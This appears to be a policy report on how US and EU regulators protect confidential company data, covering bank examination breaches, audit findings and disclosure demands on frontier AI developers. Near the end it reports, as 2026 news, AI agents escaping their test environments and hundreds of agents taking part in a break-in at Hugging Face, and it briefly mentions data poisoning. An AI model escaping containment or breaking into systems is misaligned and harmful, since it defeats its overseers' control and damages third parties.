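JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Robertson and colleagues. Citigroup continued, perhaps because it felt less free to resist. It was under an OCC consent order, a formal agreement to fix problems, which brought closer supervision.

With the pause, the banks showed that they could refuse to use the regulator's own channels, even though the law required them to provide the information. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called it "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC", which seems too strong because examiners working at the banks could still see what they needed.

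According to SIFMA, the banks responded to the OCC breach much as they would to a breach at a supplier. They followed their procedures for outside parties, disconnected from the OCC's systems and paused transfers of sensitive data. Some local examiners still expected them to send files as usual while headquarters investigated. The trade associations argued that forcing banks to reconnect too early could make them break their own security policies.

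The OCC's delay in telling banks about the breach increased their distrust. Some banks learned how serious it was only from Bloomberg's reporting in April. The OCC and other bank regulators require banks to report significant computer incidents within 36 hours, but the OCC sent its detailed letter 61 days after confirming the intrusion. The agency needed some of that time to find out what the intruders had read, but it could have warned banks in February that the affected mailboxes belonged to officials who handled their files.

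The industry had already asked for faster warnings. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers entered federal agencies through compromised software, a joint group of financial firms and regulators studied how to protect shared data. In a 2022 report, the group recommended that agencies notify affected firms within 72 hours. The trade associations complained that regulators had not followed its recommendations.

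### Reading files at the bank

In their letter, the associations asked the government to let firms keep sensitive data on their own systems. Examiners would read the files at the bank or on a computer the bank controlled, with limits on copying and printing. The associations also wanted agencies to delete highly sensitive material they already held and to combine overlapping examinations. Staff at financial firms reported receiving about 100 information requests before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which repeated other agencies' requests.

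The OCC had meanwhile asked two security firms to examine BankNet (its portal for banks) and its system for transferring large files. In February 2026 an independent researcher reported a vulnerability in both. The OCC took the systems offline, fixed the problem and concluded from months of logs that nobody else had exploited the vulnerability. It may have appeared after the firms' reviews, but a bank deciding whether to trust the portal could reasonably ask why outside experts had not prevented it.

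On 16 July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators accepted much of what the banks had requested. Their joint statement lets examiners review highly sensitive material on site without moving it to agency systems. The agencies also promised to tell banks about any potential or confirmed material breach of supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) described this promise as new.

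Bank managers propose which documents deserve extra protection, and the agencies decide whether to apply it. According to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026), examples of such documents include network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which a bank hires people to attack its own systems.

If the OCC had followed these rules in 2023, fewer of the banks' technical papers might have reached its mailboxes. Banks would have heard about the breach by mid-February 2025, assuming the OCC recognised that supervisory information might be involved. But the rules would not have helped the OCC detect the intruders sooner. They also give less protection to what examiners write, and an email summarising a bank's weaknesses could be more useful to an intruder than the original papers.

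Keeping the files at the bank may make it harder for examiners to compare banks or check this year's answers against last year's. In SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*, trade associations go further and recommend giving examiners summaries or excerpts instead of some complete files. A bank that wants to hide a problem could leave it out of the summary. On-site access to the whole file is a better compromise, because it removes the agency's copy without letting the bank choose what examiners see.

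### A Federal Reserve adviser's meetings in China

A foreign government can recruit someone who already has access to an agency's secrets instead of breaking into its computers. John Rogers advised the Federal Reserve Board's international finance division from 2010 to 2021 and could see restricted papers on monetary policy. In January 2025 agents arrested him on charges that he had conspired to steal Federal Reserve trade secrets for China, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted on Charges of Economic Espionage*.

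Prosecutors said that from 2017 a former adviser to the Federal Reserve Board of Governors met a Chinese intelligence operative, Hummin Lee, and Lee's associates in hotel rooms in China, where he pretended to teach academic classes. He printed restricted documents for one trip and removed the classification markings from others before emailing them to himself. In return, he received money, university posts and help with his new wife. The Department of Justice gave these details in its announcement *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*.

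The secrets belonged to the Federal Reserve, not to companies. China held about $1.5 trillion in US Treasury securities, whose prices react to interest rates. Prosecutors argued that China could have made enormous trading profits by knowing the Federal Reserve's decisions in advance.

In February 2020, investigators from the Federal Reserve's inspector general asked Rogers whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board, and he answered, "Never." In February 2026, a jury acquitted him of conspiring to steal the information but convicted him of making a false statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July, Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced him to 38 months in prison, less than the 60 months prosecutors had requested.

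The sentencing announcement presents the spying as fact and does not mention the acquittal. His conviction for lying suggests that the jury believed he had shared something restricted, but it does not establish that he conspired to steal secrets for China. His sentence was still more than three times the maximum under the Trade Secrets Act for disclosing a company's secrets.

### Are the secrets safer with the company?

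When a company files a secret with an agency, intruders can steal it from either place. Suppose 50 banks and the regulator that holds copies of all their files each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If these risks are independent, each bank's chance of losing its secrets rises from 2% to almost 4%. A breach at the regulator could also expose all 50 banks at once, whereas breaches at the banks themselves would usually happen one at a time.

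A regulator may be at greater risk than a typical bank because one successful attack could yield so much data. SIFMA made this argument about agencies' "concentrated repositories" of sensitive information. Regulators also write assessments of each bank's weaknesses, which could help an attacker choose a target.

But state-backed hackers also break into companies. Fortune reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, is believed to have compromised nine US telecommunications carriers. Criminals break into companies too, as the newswire thefts showed, so a company's secrets can be stolen even if it never gives them to the government.

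Agencies' security is also hard to separate from that of companies. The intruders at the Treasury came in through an outside provider. The OCC relied on a contractor to run its email, and Microsoft noticed the intrusion.

No study seems to compare how often intruders breach regulators with how often they breach regulated firms. Such a study would have to allow for different reporting rules and undiscovered breaches. The trade associations want agencies to meet the same security standards as banks, which implies that agencies fall short, but the associations' members also benefit from handing over less information.

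How much risk a company adds by filing secrets with a regulator probably depends on how well the company protects its own files. A large bank may have better defences than its regulator, so the regulator's copy could be the easiest one to steal. A small chemical manufacturer may have weaker defences than the government. Filing its security plan still adds some risk, but an intruder might have found it easier to steal the plan from the manufacturer.

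## What have auditors found about agencies' safeguards?

Most of the public evidence on how well US agencies protect companies' information comes from inspectors general and the GAO. They have found weak access controls, unencrypted data and poor record-keeping at agencies that hold trade secrets, bank examination files and stock exchanges' security plans, but few of their audits identify a secret that leaked.

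### What auditors check

Auditors usually compare an agency's practice with a list of controls. For GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a review of the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, they chose controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The main questions were:

- Did the right managers approve each person's access, and does the person's account match what they approved?
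- Did the agency screen and train people before giving them access, and did they sign its security rules?
- Is information encrypted on laptops and when it leaves the agency?
- Does the agency log what people do, and does anyone read the logs?
- When people leave, does the agency close their accounts and remind them of their duty to protect its data?

The auditors compared access requests with the accounts the bureau had created. They also read system logs and training records. The bureau's security rules apply to both its staff and contractors.

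Inspectors general also rate an agency's whole security programme from 1 to 5, and check whether it has carried out their earlier recommendations.

### The EPA's chemical records

Chemical companies file confidential business information (CBI) with the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2010) reviewed this programme and criticised the agency for keeping too much secret. It found the procedures for CBI requests "predisposed to protect industry information" rather than to give the public access to health and safety studies. EDF, an environmental group that quoted the passage on its blog, reported that EPA management fully accepted the conclusions.

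A later audit, in August 2023, found weaknesses in record-keeping. Until September 2021, the CBI systems used to review new chemicals could not properly track edits to records, according to AgencyIQ's *EPA OIG chides EPA for consistency and transparency in decisions*. The record-keeping systems were also "often inaccessible". Of 52 internal guidance documents the auditors examined, 36 were out of date and 48 were unsigned drafts.

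The audit did not report that anyone had taken a company's secrets. But investigators will have more trouble working out how a leak happened if a system cannot show who changed a record. Frequent breakdowns also give staff a reason to keep copies elsewhere. According to The National Law Review, the inspector general recommended that the EPA find the root causes of the technical faults.

### Exchange secrets on unencrypted laptops

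The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets inspected the computer networks of stock exchanges and clearing agencies, which settle trades. Exchanges took part voluntarily. In 2005 the division set up a computer security laboratory because the GAO had recommended that its staff become more skilled in technology.

An anonymous complaint led the inspector general to investigate the laboratory in January 2011. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Into Misuse of Resources and Violations of Information Technology Security Policies* (2012), staff had taken laptops without encryption or antivirus software on inspections. The laboratory had 28 laptops, but staff supplied the requested security details for only nine. Five of those had no encryption, and four had no antivirus software. A sixth appeared to be encrypted, but its user admitted turning encryption on only to produce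 evidence for the investigators.

Staff left unprotected laptops in hotel rooms and connected them to public wireless networks. One employee sent unencrypted non-public data to and from a personal email account. The laboratory's intrusion detection system was out of use for several months, and its logs from before 26 October 2011 were missing.

The laptops held maps of the New York Stock Exchange's and Nasdaq's computer systems, along with the exchanges' emergency plans, according to an unnamed exchange official cited in Fox Business' *SEC Staffers Took Laptops With Critical Market Info to Hacker Conference*. Unnamed sources in Fox Business' *SEC left computers vulnerable to cyber attacks* said some SEC staff took unprotected devices to Black Hat, a conference for computer hacking experts. It is unclear why the staff took them there.

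Nobody reported a laptop lost or stolen, and an SEC spokesman said there was "no evidence" that information had reached the wrong hands. The missing logs make that less reassuring. The SEC put two employees on leave and told them it might revoke their eligibility for sensitive work, and both then resigned.

The SEC laboratory's staff had to secure their own equipment, and nobody checked that they had done so. The laboratory worked outside the SEC's technology office, which did not configure the laboratory's laptops, and for several years the laboratory's own managers could not open its door with their badges. Lack of money or training does not explain the failure. The SEC approved almost $1.2 million for the laboratory's equipment, software and other costs over five years, and training cost an average of $20,000 per person a year.

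### Eighty-seven weaknesses at the FDA

In 2016 the GAO examined seven FDA systems, some of which held confidential industry data. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) reported that the FDA had not fully or consistently controlled access to these systems. The auditors found 87 weaknesses, 58 of them in access controls, according to FDAnews' *FDA Has Not Fully Executed Data Security Measures, GAO Finds* (2016).

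The GAO found that the FDA had failed to limit users' access, encrypt sensitive data and monitor system activity adequately, ExecutiveGov reported. The findings came five years after agents arrested Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist who looked up drug decisions in an agency database before trading on them. The GAO also criticised the agency's risk assessments, its tests of security controls and its training for staff with important security duties, according to Lamb.

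The GAO made 15 recommendations about the FDA's security programme and 166 technical ones. The FDA said it had already carried out 12 of the 15 and 102 of the 166, and expected to finish the remaining programme recommendations within a few months and the technical ones within a year. If the agency's figures are right, this speed suggests that many of the faults were easy to fix once identified.

### A well-rated programme that declined

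The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) holds confidential supervisory records on banks and other financial firms. Its inspector general had rated its security programme at level 4, "managed and measurable". In the fiscal 2025 audit, the inspector general lowered the rating to level 2 and called the programme "not effective", according to FedScoop's *CFPB’s cybersecurity program ‘not effective’ after staff cuts, watchdog says*.

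The auditors partly blamed the departure of many employees and the loss of contractors who had monitored and tested the bureau's systems. The CFPB was also accepting security risks without documenting an analysis of them and running outdated software that no longer received security updates.

A year later, a new audit published on 28 October found that the bureau was still at level 2, Hill (2026) reported in *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*. By then the CFPB had lost nearly 30% of its staff since September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. One person was responsible for its data inventory. Ten of 14 earlier recommendations remained open, though the inspector general was reviewing new evidence that might close nine of them.

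The CFPB had also left hardware in four regional offices that it vacated in 2025. More than 18 months later, it had not checked whether the equipment was secure, according to MeriTalk's *CFPB Watchdog Flags Unsecured Hardware at Vacated Offices* (2026). The bureau replied that it had never kept databases with sensitive information there and had begun clearing the offices.

The CFPB's chief information officer said the October audit lacked context. He reported no major security incidents in fiscal 2026, a 55% fall in vulnerabilities and the closure of 46 systems. None of these counted towards the rating. The improvements may be real even at level 2, which means that an agency has written policies but does not apply them consistently. The CFPB still holds files that banks sent when its programme was at level 4, and now protects them less well.

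### What is known about DOGE's access

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025 to modernise federal technology. In the same order, he directed agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a 29 September report on six agencies.

Critics worried that DOGE could help X, Elon Musk's social network, at its competitors' expense. X was planning a payments service, and DOGE, which Musk backed, had asked the CFPB for industry data. At a House hearing in July 2026, Democrats pressed the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, on what DOGE had seen. He answered that his job had been to let the administration do its work at the bureau, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats grill Vought over DOGE’s CFPB data dives*.

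The most detailed audit covers the Treasury's payment bureau, whose systems handle payments to the government's suppliers as well as tax refunds and benefits. One DOGE employee had direct access to three of these systems and could view, copy and print their data. For about a day, the bureau mistakenly let this employee change records in one of them. The GAO found no sign that the employee changed any.

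On 30 January 2025 the same employee emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet to two DOGE staff at another agency without permission. It listed more than 350 people and what the US Agency for International Development had paid them. A colleague had asked the bureau's staff for the file and passed it on. The employee did not get access to payment data in the bureau's systems until the next day, so stricter limits on that access would not have prevented the email.

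The bureau's filter missed the email because the filter looked mainly for personal data going to recipients outside the federal government. Staff found the email when they examined the employee's laptop after the employee resigned on 6 February. The Treasury disclosed the email in March in sworn statements for lawsuits over DOGE's access.

The colleague had no account, but bureau staff opened systems and showed the colleague what was in them. This "over the shoulder" access left no logs linked to the colleague, so the bureau could not give the GAO a full list of the systems the colleague had seen.

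The GAO selected 14 controls, one of which did not apply. The bureau had fully met five of the other 13, partly met seven and failed one. It had not made the employee sign its security rules or complete its security training before granting access, and nobody held an exit interview. Bureau officials considered the emailed spreadsheet a low risk because it contained no addresses, birth dates or Social Security numbers. The bureau agreed with three of the GAO's six recommendations and took no clear position on the others, partly because the employee had worked for the Treasury rather than the bureau itself.

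Government Executive (2026) reported that a federal judge limited DOGE's access to Treasury systems in 2025 but later allowed some access. The order was a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, so it did not settle whether the access was lawful.

The GAO learned much less at the six agencies in its September report. Four of them, including the SEC and the CFPB, said DOGE staff were given access to a total of more than 23 systems for functions such as personnel, finance and contracts. The GAO could not determine how much access the staff had. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not identify the systems, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

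The CFPB and the SEC told the GAO they had found no security or privacy incidents involving DOGE. The GAO could not verify this because neither agency let it see the systems that track incidents and user activity, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. The CFPB called the review a "fishing expedition". Other agencies cited lawsuits or disputed the GAO's authority. The GAO replied that it had a legal right to the information and had routinely obtained and protected such material in earlier audits.

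At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, the GAO found that DOGE staff had requested access to several systems but had not signed in between 16 April and 25 July 2025. This finding does not cover March, when, according to a whistleblower, DOGE extracted large amounts of data. The GAO left the period before 16 April to the board's inspector general.

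The GAO also tried to check for conflicts of interest. It identified 206 DOGE staff in the Executive Office of the President but obtained training or disclosure records for only 64, of whom 38 had filed financial disclosures, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. At least 27 DOGE officials held a status that let them keep outside jobs. The Executive Office said DOGE staff had received the same training as its other employees, but it did not provide the records.

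These audits show that the Treasury bureau's safeguards were inadequate and that one file left the bureau improperly, but not whether anyone in DOGE read a company's secrets or used them to help a competitor.

### The same faults at different agencies

Several weaknesses recur in these audits and in the inspector general's report on the CPSC, which mistakenly released manufacturers' data. Most of these weaknesses also contributed to leaks.

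| Fault | Where auditors found it | A leak that it helped or could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Access broader than approved or needed | FDA, Treasury payment bureau | Littlejohn's searches of tax records |
| Sensitive data without encryption | FDA, SEC laboratory, Treasury payment bureau, CPSC | Most of the CPSC's improper emails |
| Incomplete logs or monitoring | EPA, FDA, SEC laboratory, Treasury payment bureau, CFPB | Littlejohn's uploads to private websites |
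| Missing security or data-handling training | FDA, Treasury payment bureau, CPSC | The CPSC's releases |
| Missing or outdated written rules | EPA, SEC laboratory, Treasury payment bureau, CPSC | The CPSC's releases |
| Weak checks when people leave | Treasury payment bureau | Files taken by departing FDIC staff |

Auditors had warned about weaknesses before at least three known leaks: the CPSC's releases, Littlejohn's thefts and the theft of test filings from EDGAR. The CPSC's inspector general had identified the faults behind the agency's later releases, but it is unclear whether the GAO had found the software defect that the EDGAR hackers exploited.

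Three cases are too few to show how well audits predict leaks, and warnings may have preceded other leaks. Auditors also find serious weaknesses that lead to no known loss, as with the SEC's laptops and the FDA's seven systems.

### Why a bad audit may not mean more leaks

Audits measure controls, so they can miss leaks by people who are authorized to see the information. Even perfect password and encryption controls would not have stopped Liang, who was allowed to use the FDA's database, or Jason Gross, who had access to the New York Fed documents that he sent to a friend at Goldman Sachs.

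Agencies that auditors examine more often tend to look worse. Auditors found the FDA's 87 weaknesses in a detailed technical review of seven systems, while the EPA's 2023 audit was mainly about delays in reviewing chemicals, so comparing the two would reveal little about which agency protects secrets better. An agency that refuses to cooperate may even avoid criticism of its controls, because auditors cannot list faults in systems they have not seen.

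Auditors can get closer to measuring losses by staging a theft, as the Commerce Department's inspector general did at the export-control bureau. A company deciding whether to trust an agency with its files would learn more from how quickly the agency noticed the staged theft than from a rating of its written policies.

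## What does the record imply for giving governments frontier AI model information?

Frontier model information is confidential material about the most capable AI models, such as their weights, training methods, unpublished test results and security plans. Governments have begun to demand some of it. There seems to be no public case of an agency losing a developer's weights or training methods, so the evidence about the risk comes from other industries. That evidence applies to some kinds of this information much better than others.

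### What a leak of each kind would do

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model straight away. A competitor that reads a drug dossier still has to set up production and get its own product approved, which gives the owner time to go to court. Drug makers can also patent their drugs. Trade secret law is the only intellectual property protection for weights, according to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), and that protection ends when the secret becomes public.

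The CPSC persuaded most recipients of its mistaken releases to return or destroy the data, but someone who stole model weights to use them would be unlikely to agree to that. Paying damages to the developer also would not help people outside the company, who might suffer most of the harm if, for example, criminals removed the model's safeguards and used it for hacking.

The size of model weights is not a reliable safeguard on its own. Moving such large files should be easier to notice than emailing a formula, but Littlejohn got around the IRS's controls on large downloads.

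| Information | What a leak could do | Closest earlier case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Let the recipient run the model at once | Littlejohn's bulk copying of tax records | Weights are a working product, and their misuse could harm outsiders |
| Training methods | Help a competitor build a better model | The thyroid drug process on the FDA's website | The FDA could check competitors' applications for signs of copying, but a developer may never have to file its methods |
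| Capability and safety results | Move share prices, embarrass the developer or show attackers what a model can do | Liang's trades on drug decisions; the EMA emails | Some results could themselves help a reader to misuse the model |
| Security plans | Show a thief how to reach the weights | The break-in at CISA's chemical plant database | Changing the locks afterwards would not recover stolen weights |
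| Incident reports | Damage reputations or reveal an unrepaired flaw | The CPSC's injury data | A report may also contain secrets of another company whose systems the model entered |

Training methods are probably the easiest information to take from an agency, because an official can remember the main idea. Musser attributes progress in AI to management, technical know-how, better data selection and heavy spending on computing, rather than to patentable inventions. A reviewer who joined a competitor could pass on such knowledge without copying a document. Even general information about how a developer collects data can help an attacker plant manipulated material where the developer will collect it, a technique called data poisoning.

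Unpublished test results are more like the FDA's pending drug decisions. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, and a result that delayed a major release could move their share prices. An official could also bet on a release date on a prediction market, as prosecutors say the soldier Gannon Van Dyke bet on a military operation. Trades and bets would leave records, unlike a private conversation in which an official told a company which safety tests a competitor's model had failed.

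### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers over developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. One of these lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to prepare, and any other information it needs to check compliance (Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*).

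According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The AI Office could enforce these powers from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that one group of requests, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The other, on copyright and training data, went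 to about 20 (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety requests covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. Full answers would contain much of the information a thief would want. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing a test.

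On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In the best-known incident, about 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

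In July, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for its tests of AI models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access to a model can include its weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach.

The regulation does not specify whether access to weights includes taking a copy. To test whether a model can help someone write malicious software, the AI Office could send it questions over the internet, examine the weights on the developer's computers, or ask for a copy to study in Brussels. Only the copy would give intruders a second place from which to steal the weights. The Commission must set out the technical means and conditions in each decision requesting access, so it can choose among these options case by case.

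### What secrecy the EU promises in return

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers confidentiality. Recital 167, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that everyone involved in applying the Act should protect trade secrets and confidential business information. EU officials also have a general duty of professional secrecy under the Treaty.

The July regulation extends both duties to the outside experts who test models. The Commission must consider an expert's security procedures before appointing them, and it may end the appointment if the expert fails to protect a company's secrets. The regulation sets no fine or other penalty for an expert or official who leaks. Staff discipline, a contract or national criminal law may still apply, but the penalty for a developer that fails to cooperate is much clearer than the penalty for someone who leaks the developer's secrets.

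Another provision could make a leak harder to trace. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model, as far as needed to protect the test. This is reasonable, because a developer that could see the test questions might adjust the model to pass. But the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log instead.

Competitors' lawyers may also see a developer's files. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine and sends the accused company its preliminary findings, it must normally show that company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the full, unredacted file. The file may include other developers' documents. These advisers must sign terms that forbid sharing the documents, even with their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. The regulation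 treats a developer that volunteers documents as having agreed to this access.

The rules may still be too protective of companies. An article in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 sets a high bar for regulators while letting companies obstruct access just by claiming that something is confidential. The July regulation addresses part of this criticism. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object.

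### The FTC's leaked demand to OpenAI

On 13 July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and published a redacted copy of the agency's demand for information. The investigation was supposed to be non-public, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. In the 20-page demand, the FTC asked about, among other things, the data OpenAI had used to train its models and how it filtered their inputs and outputs.

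Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "very disappointing" that the FTC's request had begun with a leak and that this did not help build trust. He also said the company would work with the FTC, The National (2023) reported. The law blog site LexBlog (2023) described leaks of the FTC's consumer protection investigations as fairly rare.

In September Senator Ted Cruz asked the FTC how the document had leaked, who was responsible and what the agency was doing about it. In his letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), he also argued that the FTC had no authority to regulate AI in this way. It is unclear whether the agency ever identified the source. OpenAI also had the demand, so the leak did not necessarily come from the FTC.

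The published document contained the agency's questions but none of OpenAI's answers, so it is weak evidence that the FTC would fail to protect a developer's technical secrets. News of an investigation can still hurt a company by itself. The European Commission avoided a similar dispute in November 2026 because Virkkunen herself announced the new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

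A developer can also lose a secret because the law requires it to publish. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI describe their training data in general terms on their websites, including where the data came from, who owns them and whether they are copyrighted. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claimed the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argued that competitors would get "a roadmap" to how it trains its models.

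On 4 March 2026 a federal court in California refused to block the law while the case continued. The court accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets, but it found that xAI's claim was unlikely to succeed because it was too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case by CAIDP, an AI policy centre that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026.

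LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. This suggests that a developer can comply without revealing much, though xAI's data could still contain secrets.

A more detailed law could be harder to defend in court. Musser cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys all its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other weighed the law's economic effect and the companies' expectations, as the Supreme Court had done in *Monsanto*. If courts adopted the first view, a state that required developers to publish their training methods would probably have to pay for them.

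California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers to disclose information about their safety testing procedures. A procedure can be much less revealing than a dataset or a method, so a takings claim against that kind of disclosure would probably be harder to win.

### The case for giving agencies little

Banks have made the most developed argument for leaving sensitive data on companies' own systems, which their trade associations asked regulators to do after the OCC breach. Their reasons apply more strongly to model weights. An agency that collected the weights of several leading models would be an exceptionally attractive target, and one intrusion could do permanent damage.

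The prospect of punishment or compensation after a leak offers developers little reassurance. Prosecutors seldom use the Trade Secrets Act, foreign hackers have mostly stayed beyond the reach of prosecutors, and it is unclear whether companies that sued the government recovered much. For a start-up whose main asset is its model weights, a right to sue several years later might be worthless.

Altman and Cruz instead raised the concern that leaks make companies less willing to cooperate. xAI objects to publication rather than confidential filing. None of them argued that agencies should receive no information, and the banks accepted that examiners would read their files on site.

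### The case for compulsory submission

Morten argues that companies use secrecy to hide dangers, and that regulators can reveal those dangers only if they hold the information. His best example is the Winthrop Chemical Company's contaminated antibiotic. The FDA publicized the company's methods, and that publicity led to manufacturing controls that now apply to the whole American drug industry.

His other main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued to obtain technical details of the flight control system, arguing that outside experts needed them to judge whether the aviation regulator was right to let the plane fly again. A trial court ruled against the group, which had appealed by the time Morten wrote. The regulator already had Boeing's submissions, so the dispute was mainly about who should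 be able to check the regulator's work. Morten proposes "bounded gardens", in which an agency shows secrets to approved researchers under conditions, but not to competitors.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, makes a similar argument about AI. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about how AI systems work and affect people.

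Developers do not always control their own systems either. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The escapes were failures to contain models, not thefts of trade secrets, but they weaken the claim that information is safe as long as it stays with the developer. They also show why a regulator needs incident reports to warn other companies about escapes.

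Drug companies and banks have given regulators their secrets for decades without either industry collapsing. This shows that companies can tolerate some leaks, but not that leaks are rare, because nobody has counted them. The record is also a poor guide to the risk of sharing model weights, because a bank can recover from a leaked examination report, while stolen weights could stay in use for as long as the model was worth running.

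Agencies need incident reports and safety results in order to act, so the case for submitting these is strongest. Model weights are the strongest case for withholding, because an agency can usually test a model without keeping a copy.

### Which safeguards do earlier leaks support?

Collecting less information is the most certain protection, as the theft of real results from EDGAR's test filings showed. An agency can often ask for a test result instead of the method behind it. Musser suggests that regulators set numerical performance standards for some harms, such as unfair treatment of different groups, because a developer can meet these without revealing its training data. But an agency that asks for too little may miss a danger, and Virkkunen's complaint about incidents suggests this already happens.

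If regulators view files without copying them, there is also no agency copy to steal. American bank regulators adopted this approach for highly sensitive files only in July 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. An examiner can still remember or write down what a file contained. Viewing can also go unrecorded, as when staff at the Treasury's payment bureau opened systems for a colleague from DOGE who had no account.

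There is better evidence that logs help, provided someone reads them. Software on Liang's computer helped show which drug files he opened before he traded, and unusual account activity exposed the intruders at the OCC. But in both cases the misuse went on for well over a year before anyone noticed. For tests under the AI Act, an independent body could keep a sealed record of the Commission's access. The developer could not read it during the test, but investigators could open it if they suspected a leak.

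A law against leaking AI model information needs to cover contractors explicitly, as the tax law did in Littlejohn's case, because agencies are likely to rely heavily on outside testers. Littlejohn's case is evidence that such a law makes punishment possible, but not that it deters leaks, since he knew the rules and stole the records anyway.

The evidence for limiting moves to competitors is weaker. Bansal was under a restriction when he joined Goldman Sachs, and it did not stop a friend at the New York Fed from sending him documents. The EU's July regulation requires disclosure of some moves but does not forbid them. If an adviser who has seen a full case file joins the accused company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end, the adviser and the accused company must tell the Commission. The rule does not cover the Commission's own staff. A long ban could deter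 the recruits agencies need most, people with recent experience of frontier models.

Punishing recipients of leaks is more promising, since insiders reported the leaks at both Goldman Sachs and KPMG. This evidence is indirect, because the Goldman employee reported the leak before the firm had paid any penalty for it. The AI Act fines that Mondaq describes are for failing to cooperate with the Commission, so the EU might need a separate rule against using leaked files. Such a rule would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

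Governments also have to decide how much secrecy to promise developers. After *Monsanto*, a developer should want an explicit guarantee, while an agency may prefer to promise nothing. Musser advises governments to be clear about what they may later publish, but notes that some scholars think a government is not allowed to make companies give up their property rights in return for a licence.

A law could partly satisfy both sides by listing in advance what the agency will publish, such as a summary of safety results, and guaranteeing secrecy for weights and training methods. If the agency broke the guarantee, an arbitrator could set a value on the loss, as under the pesticide law. Musser thinks such a procedure would make courts less likely to strike down an entire disclosure law.

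A guarantee of this kind would probably not cover theft by hackers, because the government itself would not have taken the property. A developer that wanted compensation for a break-in would need to get the agency to accept that liability in writing before the developer shared any information.
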